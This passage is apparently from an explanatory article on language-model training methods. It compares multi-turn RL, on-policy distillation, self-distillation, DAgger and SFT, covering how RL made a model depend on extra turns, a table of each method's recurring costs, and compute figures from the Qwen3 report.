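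The RL-trained model came to depend on having enough turns to recover from its mistakes. With the full number of turns, it solved 59.0% of the programming problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 48.3% before RL. With a quarter of the turns, it solved 29.2%, compared with 34.0% before. The quality of its individual actions declined during training even as more of its rollouts succeeded. A reward for eventual success does little to train a model to get an action right the first time if it can try again. Zhu and colleagues largely avoided this dependence on extra turns by varying the number of turns during training and stating the limit in the prompt. The model then solved 38.1% with a quarter of the turns and 61.2% with all of them.

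### What each method costs

The methods differ in what a developer must have before training and in what has to be done again as the model changes.

| Method | Needs | Main recurring cost |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstrations | None; the demonstrations can be reused |
| DAgger | An expert who is available throughout | An expert's answer for every new state |
| Scheduled sampling | Demonstrations | Tokens from the current model |
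| On-policy distillation | A teacher whose probabilities are readable | New rollouts and the teacher's scores |
| Self-distillation | Demonstrations that the model can use | New rollouts, plus a second reading with the demonstration |
| RL | A checking program or other source of reward | Many new rollouts per prompt |

On-policy distillation usually needs fewer rollouts than RL because it scores every token. In one of Zhao and colleagues' settings, one rollout per prompt worked about as well as eight, whereas Zhu and colleagues' RL used 16 per task. In RL methods that compare rollouts of the same task with one another, the model learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail every rollout in about 85% of groups of 16.

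The Qwen3 Technical Report (2025) compares RL with on-policy distillation, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. RL took 17,920 GPU-hours to reach 67.6% on AIME 2024, while distillation took about 1,800 and reached 74.4%. Tang and Yang note that, in the same report, distillation also raised the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, and RL didn't. So distillation doesn't always reduce the range of problems a model can solve, even though it can make the model's choice of individual tokens less varied.

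Such figures leave out the compute needed to train the teacher. The teachers that worked best for Zhao and colleagues were copies of the student after RL, and a developer who has such a copy has already run the RL and could use that copy directly. Distillation makes more sense for combining several specialist copies into one model, as DeepSeek does, or when a strong teacher already exists.
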